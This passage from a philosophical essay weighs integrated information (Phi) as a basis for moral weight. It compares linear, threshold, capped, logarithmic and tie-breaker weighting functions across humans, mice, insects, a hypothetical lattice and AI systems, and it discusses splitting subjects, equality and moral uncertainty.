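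A salmon almost certainly has more neurons than a bee, but the 2023 estimates put the bee slightly ahead, at 0.071 against 0.056. Rethink Priorities finds this implausible too, and says the difference is small compared with the uncertainty. If Φ grows steeply with the size of the main complex, the animal with the larger one would get nearly all the moral weight, and we don't know which animal that is. Φ is also harder to apply to insects because some invertebrates rely more on neurons whose signals vary by degrees, whereas the worked calculations of Φ use units that are either on or off.

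In all these cases, Φ depends on how the parts of a brain affect one another, which is more plausible than counting the parts. But the answer is fairly clear only for the cerebellum, where we already had patients' reports.

### Machines

Φ is defined for computer chips, but to use a neuron count we would have to decide whether a machine's "neurons" are its transistors or the simulated units in its software, and the two choices could give very different weights.

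Trait lists are weaker evidence about AI systems than about animals. Shared ancestry makes it likely that a pig that avoids a place where it was hurt feels something like our pain, but a program that avoids penalties has no such ancestry. The project's own researchers think welfare ranges for AI systems are practically impossible to estimate if welfare consists of pleasure and pain. In 2025, Rethink Priorities developed a separate Digital Consciousness Model, which draws on several theories of consciousness to assess AI systems.

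| Test | Φ | Neuron count | Trait list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can we measure it? | No, except in idealised systems of about a dozen units | Yes for many mammals and birds, but nobody has done it for farmed salmon or carp | Partly, because many traits are unstudied |
| Does it respond to valence? | No | No | Partly. Some traits concern emotion, but the score estimates the welfare range and not how the animal feels now |
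| Does it give ratios? | Yes on paper, but no experiment supports them | Yes, but a hen can be 1/390 or 1/11 of a human, depending on the power | Yes, but they depend on the formula and on which traits are listed |
| Does it apply to machines? | Yes, to their hardware | Not without a rule for what counts as a neuron | Poorly, because the same behaviour may not indicate the same feeling |
| Does it stay finite in practice? | Finite for any finite system, but it may grow so fast that one subject outweighs all others | Yes, it grows only in step with the number of neurons | Yes, most estimates lie between 0 and about 1 |

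## Thresholds, caps and compressed scales

Most of the trouble with large systems comes from setting the weight equal to Φ, which the Φ-weighted sum doesn't require. The weighting function w could instead flatten out as Φ rises, or ignore most differences in Φ.

### Five weighting functions

Suppose a mouse has a Φ of 10^20 ibits, a human 10^40 and a huge lattice 10^400. All of them are in pain at −0.5 on their own scales. (We have to assume that the lattice can feel pain.) We can spare one human, a thousand mice or the lattice an hour of it. With the human's weight set to 1, here are five ways to choose w:

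- Linear: the weight is proportional to Φ.
- Threshold: every complex with a Φ of at least 10^10 ibits has a weight of 1, and every other complex has a weight of 0.
- Capped: the weight is proportional to Φ up to the human's 10^40 and stays at 1 above that.
- Logarithmic: the weight is proportional to log(1 + Φ), which for numbers this large means counting the zeros. The mouse gets 20/40, the human 40/40 and the lattice 400/40.
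- Tie-breaker: every complex has a weight of 1, and Φ matters only if two options come out exactly equal.

| Form | Gain from helping the human | A thousand mice | The lattice | Whom we should help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 × 10^−18 | 5 × 10^359 | The lattice |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 500 | 0.5 | The mice |
| Capped | 0.5 | 5 × 10^−18 | 0.5 | The human or the lattice |
| Logarithmic | 0.5 | 250 | 5 | The mice |
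| Tie-breaker | 0.5 | 500 | 0.5 | The mice |

None of the five puts the human alone in first place. The capped form comes closest, but under it two lattices would outweigh the human. Without the mice, the lattice would get the help, because its claim equals the human's and the tie-breaker favors higher Φ.

A defect of the logarithmic form is that its weights depend on the unit used to measure Φ. If we measured Φ in millions of ibits, the exponents would fall to 14, 34 and 394. The mouse's weight would drop from 0.5 to 0.41 and the lattice's would rise from 10 to 11.6, although neither system had changed. Linear weights keep the same ratios in any unit.

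### Taking the logarithm twice

The lattice gets only ten times the human's weight on the logarithmic scale because its invented Φ is small by IIT's standards. If Φ grew as fast as its upper bound, a system of 11 units could have a Φ above 10^400.

The ceiling grows roughly as 2^(2^N), where N is the number of units. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi plot their bounds for relations on a double-logarithmic scale because the bounds rise steeply. The table shows what happens to a weight if Φ equals 2^(2^N) and logarithms are to base 2.

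| Units (N) | Φ | Logarithm of Φ | Logarithm of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10^308 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 20 | a number with 315,653 digits | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| 40 | a number with about 331 billion digits | about 1.1 trillion | 40 |

If we take the logarithm once, the weight still doubles with every extra unit. A lattice with 1,000 units would outweigh a 40-unit subject by a factor of about 10^289, so it would still be a utility monster. Only a second logarithm reduces the weight to N, the number of units, and the lattice then counts 25 times as much as the subject.

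Milder kinds of compression have almost no effect. Raising neuron counts to the power of 2/5, as Tomasik suggests, greatly reduces the ratios between them, but raising 2^(2^N) to the same power is equivalent to removing only 1.3 units from the system. Even taking the hundredth root is equivalent to removing only about seven.

A scale compressed enough to keep the lattice's weight within reasonable bounds therefore comes close to counting units. The result would still differ from an ordinary neuron count, because IIT determines which units belong to the complex and how large they are. The cerebellum's neurons, for instance, would probably not count. But the weight would then depend mostly on φs, which is used to identify the complex, and we would hardly need to calculate Φ.

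All this assumes that Φ grows as fast as its ceiling, but real systems may fall far short of it. Mayeux estimates that Φ grows as 2^(N²/2) for the ring. One logarithm reduces this to about N²/2, and a second compresses it far too much. Suppose a human has 16 billion units and a hen has 220 million. The hen's weight would then be about 1/5,300 of the human's after one logarithm and 0.81 after two. The reform in the farming example would do net harm at the first weight and a great deal of good at the second. If Φ grew at the ceiling's rate, two logarithms would give the hen about 1/73 of the human's weight. Nobody knows how Φ grows in brains, so we cannot tell how much compression is right.

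### Splitting and merging

The shape of w also affects whether it is better to have one large subject or several small ones. Suppose an engineer can weaken the connections between the parts of a happy system with a Φ of 100 until it divides into ten separate complexes, each an equally happy subject with a Φ of 10.

Suppose we divide a system with Φ = 100 into ten subjects with Φ = 10 each, and let w be the function that converts Φ into moral weight. If w is linear, the total weight stays at 100. If w is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly, dividing the system increases the total. With log₁₀(1 + Φ), for example, the total rises from 2.0 to 10.4. If w is convex, meaning that it rises faster and faster, dividing the system reduces the total. With Φ², it falls from 10,000 to 1,000. A convex w therefore favours fusing small subjects into large ones if their welfare is positive.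 If they are in pain, a concave w favours fusing them, because that reduces the total weight of their pain.

Under a threshold, the effect of dividing a system can depend sharply on the number of parts. With a minimum of 10, the ten parts would each get full weight, so the division would multiply the total by ten. Dividing the system into eleven parts would reduce the total to zero. A cap of 10 would reward division only until each part had a Φ of 10. The tie-breaker counts every subject equally, so it always rewards division. If public money went to subjects according to their weight, the owner of a large, happy lattice could collect more by dividing it.

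These examples hold the total Φ fixed, but fusing two systems can create an enormous amount of new Φ. In practice, the result depends on how the weight grows with the number of units. At the ring's estimated rate, the base-2 logarithm of Φ is about 794 for one 40-unit ring and 195 for each of two 20-unit rings. A logarithmic weight therefore gives the fused ring more than the two small rings combined (794 against 390), even though the logarithm is concave. Taking a second logarithm reverses this, giving the large ring 9.6 and the two small ones 7.6 each, or 15.2 together.

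There is a case that neither splitting nor merging systems should increase the total weight of their welfare. The forum post *Experience size* considers a patient whose brain has been surgically split, and assumes that each half now has its own stream of experience. Its author thinks each experience is about half as large as before, so an ice bath is about as bad for the two streams together as it was for the undivided patient. According to the post, Bob Fischer would instead give each half perhaps 0.99 of the original capacity for welfare, which makes the same ice bath 1.98 times as bad. The author's view is easier to believe, because it is hard to believe that surgery doubles an epilepsy patient's welfare.

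A weight that is neutral in this way must grow in proportion to size. If Φ grows as fast as its ceiling, this again requires taking its logarithm twice. But the post uses "size" to mean the extent of what a subject feels, and pain adds up only over the parts that hurt, such as two aching arms. As with the toothache in the crowded market, Φ covers the whole experience, so this argument works only if the painful part grows in proportion to the rest.

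### Equality between persons

Suppose two women have equally bad toothaches, and their Φ values are 10^40 and 10^44. The second woman's toothache counts 10,000 times as much as the first's with linear weights, but only 10 percent more with logarithmic weights. Logarithmic weights are much closer to equality, but if Φ grows as fast as its upper bound, one extra unit would double a person's logarithmic weight.

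The threshold and the cap both treat the women equally. But if a man's Φ drops to 10^30 when he is drowsy, a cap at 10^40 would cut his weight to a ten-billionth of its full value. To treat all conscious people equally at all times, we would have to put the cap below the lowest Φ that any of them ever has, including babies and people with severe dementia. Mice might well be above that cap too, in which case they would have the same weight as people, and a thousand mice would outweigh one human, as they do with a threshold. So a cap doesn't guarantee both equality among people and a low weight for mice.

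Under the tie-breaker, people's Φ makes no difference unless their claims are equally strong. The person with more Φ then always wins, whereas most of us would toss a coin.

### Lives barely worth living

Sebo reaches Parfit's repugnant conclusion in small steps. The conclusion is that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. The steps start with a million people who have a million units of pleasure each. Two million people with 999,999 units each seem better, and four million with 999,998 seem better still. If we keep doubling the population and taking one unit from each person, we end up with a vast number of people who have one unit each.

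None of the five forms avoids this. Ten billion people at 0.8 have a total welfare of 8 billion, and a trillion people at 0.01 have 10 billion. If everyone has the same Φ, w multiplies both totals by the same number, whatever its shape. (A threshold set above the human level would remove the problem, along with all human welfare.)

The forms do give different results when the large population consists of mice. Suppose each mouse has a welfare of 0.01. With a threshold or a tie-breaker, 800 billion mice would count as much as the ten billion happy people. With logarithmic weights, it would take 1.6 trillion. With linear or capped weights, it would take 8 × 10^31 mice, which at 20 grams each would weigh almost as much as the Sun. Linear and capped weights therefore make this version irrelevant in practice, though not in principle, but linear weights still leave the problem of the faintly happy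 lattice.

If moral weight rises only slowly with Φ, insects can count for a great deal in total. There are roughly 10^19 of them, according to *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, so even if each had a millionth of a human's weight, they would together outweigh humanity more than a thousand times over, at equal levels of welfare. The logarithmic scale would probably give each insect more than a millionth, since a human's Φ would otherwise need a million times as many digits as an insect's.

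### Is there an independent reason for any of them?

It would be easy to pick a function because it gives the answers we already wanted. A better defence of the choice would give a reason that someone could accept before seeing the results in the table.

The reason for scaling welfare linearly with Φ is the argument that welfare counts in proportion to how much of it a subject experiences. That argument has problems and may be a bad reason, but nobody devised it to give lattices more weight.

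The threshold gets some support from Lee's view that consciousness makes a being a welfare subject and that this doesn't come in degrees. But this view supports equal weights for all complexes, however small, and gives no reason for a minimum of 10^10 ibits. We might guess that very simple complexes feel nothing pleasant or unpleasant, but then we should set their welfare level to 0, not change their weight. The threshold's exact position may not matter much, though. If Φ differs as enormously between brains and small fragments as Zaeemzadeh and Tononi expect, almost any line between them would leave the same systems on each side.

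A cap at exactly the human level looks designed to keep humans on top. Someone could defend it by saying that every person has full moral status and that nothing can have more. This is a respectable view, but it bases moral status on what persons are like, and doesn't explain why Φ should set the weight of everything below them.

In IIT, Φ is already the amount of experience, so a logarithmic weight can't be justified by analogy with perceived loudness, which grows roughly with the logarithm of a sound's physical strength. A better reason is that Φ adds up contributions from relations as well as distinctions, and D distinctions that all overlap form 2^D − 1 relations, a number whose base-2 logarithm is about D. Someone who thinks relations add nothing beyond the distinctions they connect could therefore use a logarithmic weight as a rough count of distinctions. The six-unit lattice described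 earlier has 27 distinctions and 1.5 million relations, and the logarithm of the number of relations is about 20.5. This argument requires rejecting IIT's own measure of the quantity of consciousness. It also supports taking the logarithm only once, which isn't enough to keep the lattice's weight from growing very quickly if Φ grows like its ceiling.

The tie-breaker suits someone who thinks Φ might matter a little and doesn't want it to override anything else. However, exact ties almost never happen, and treating near-ties as ties can produce a circular ranking. Suppose differences below 0.1 count as ties, and Anna would gain 0.50 from a treatment, Ben 0.58 and Cara 0.66. If Anna has the most Φ and Cara the least, then Anna comes before Ben, Ben comes before Cara, and Cara comes before Anna.

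### Uncertainty about the right weight

Someone who can't decide between these forms might average them, but the average depends on whose weight we hold fixed. Suppose the linear and threshold forms are equally likely to be right. If the human's weight is 1, the mouse's is either 10^−20 or 1, so it averages about 0.5, and a thousand mice count for 500 humans. If we fix the mouse's weight at 1 instead, the human's is either 10^20 or 1 and averages 5 × 10^19, so the thousand mice count for almost nothing compared with one human. Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* describes the same problem for weights based on neuron counts. Tomasik concludes there that when the disagreement is moral, no exchange rate between the two views is the correct one. He doesn't object to averaging over factual uncertainty, such as how strongly a mouse feels pain. *The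 moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* argues that Rethink Priorities' estimates of welfare ranges escape the problem. People who use Φ only to estimate welfare ranges might escape it too, but those who use it as a multiplier of moral status can't.

Even someone who strongly prefers a gentle weight may have to give the lattice priority. Suppose she is almost certain that all subjects count equally, but gives a one-in-a-million chance to IIT combined with a linear weight. If she fixes the human's weight at 1, the lattice's expected weight is about 10^354, which outweighs everything else in her decision. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives a smaller example in which a theory with a probability of 0.00001 determines the choice because it assigns one option a value of a million. The usual remedies are to limit how much value any outcome can have, to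 ignore very small probabilities, to rescale the theories so that equally likely ones have equal influence, or to follow the most likely theory. Baker objects that a limit can make stakes of 100,000 and 10,000 look the same, and that ignoring small probabilities can make it worth accepting a tiny chance of doom for a near-certain penny. Rescaling would give a joke religion that tells people to take it easy as much influence as Peter Singer's demanding view of what we owe the poor, if someone found them equally likely. Another remedy is to imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability and they bargain over what to do, which would give IIT with a linear weight one seat in a million.
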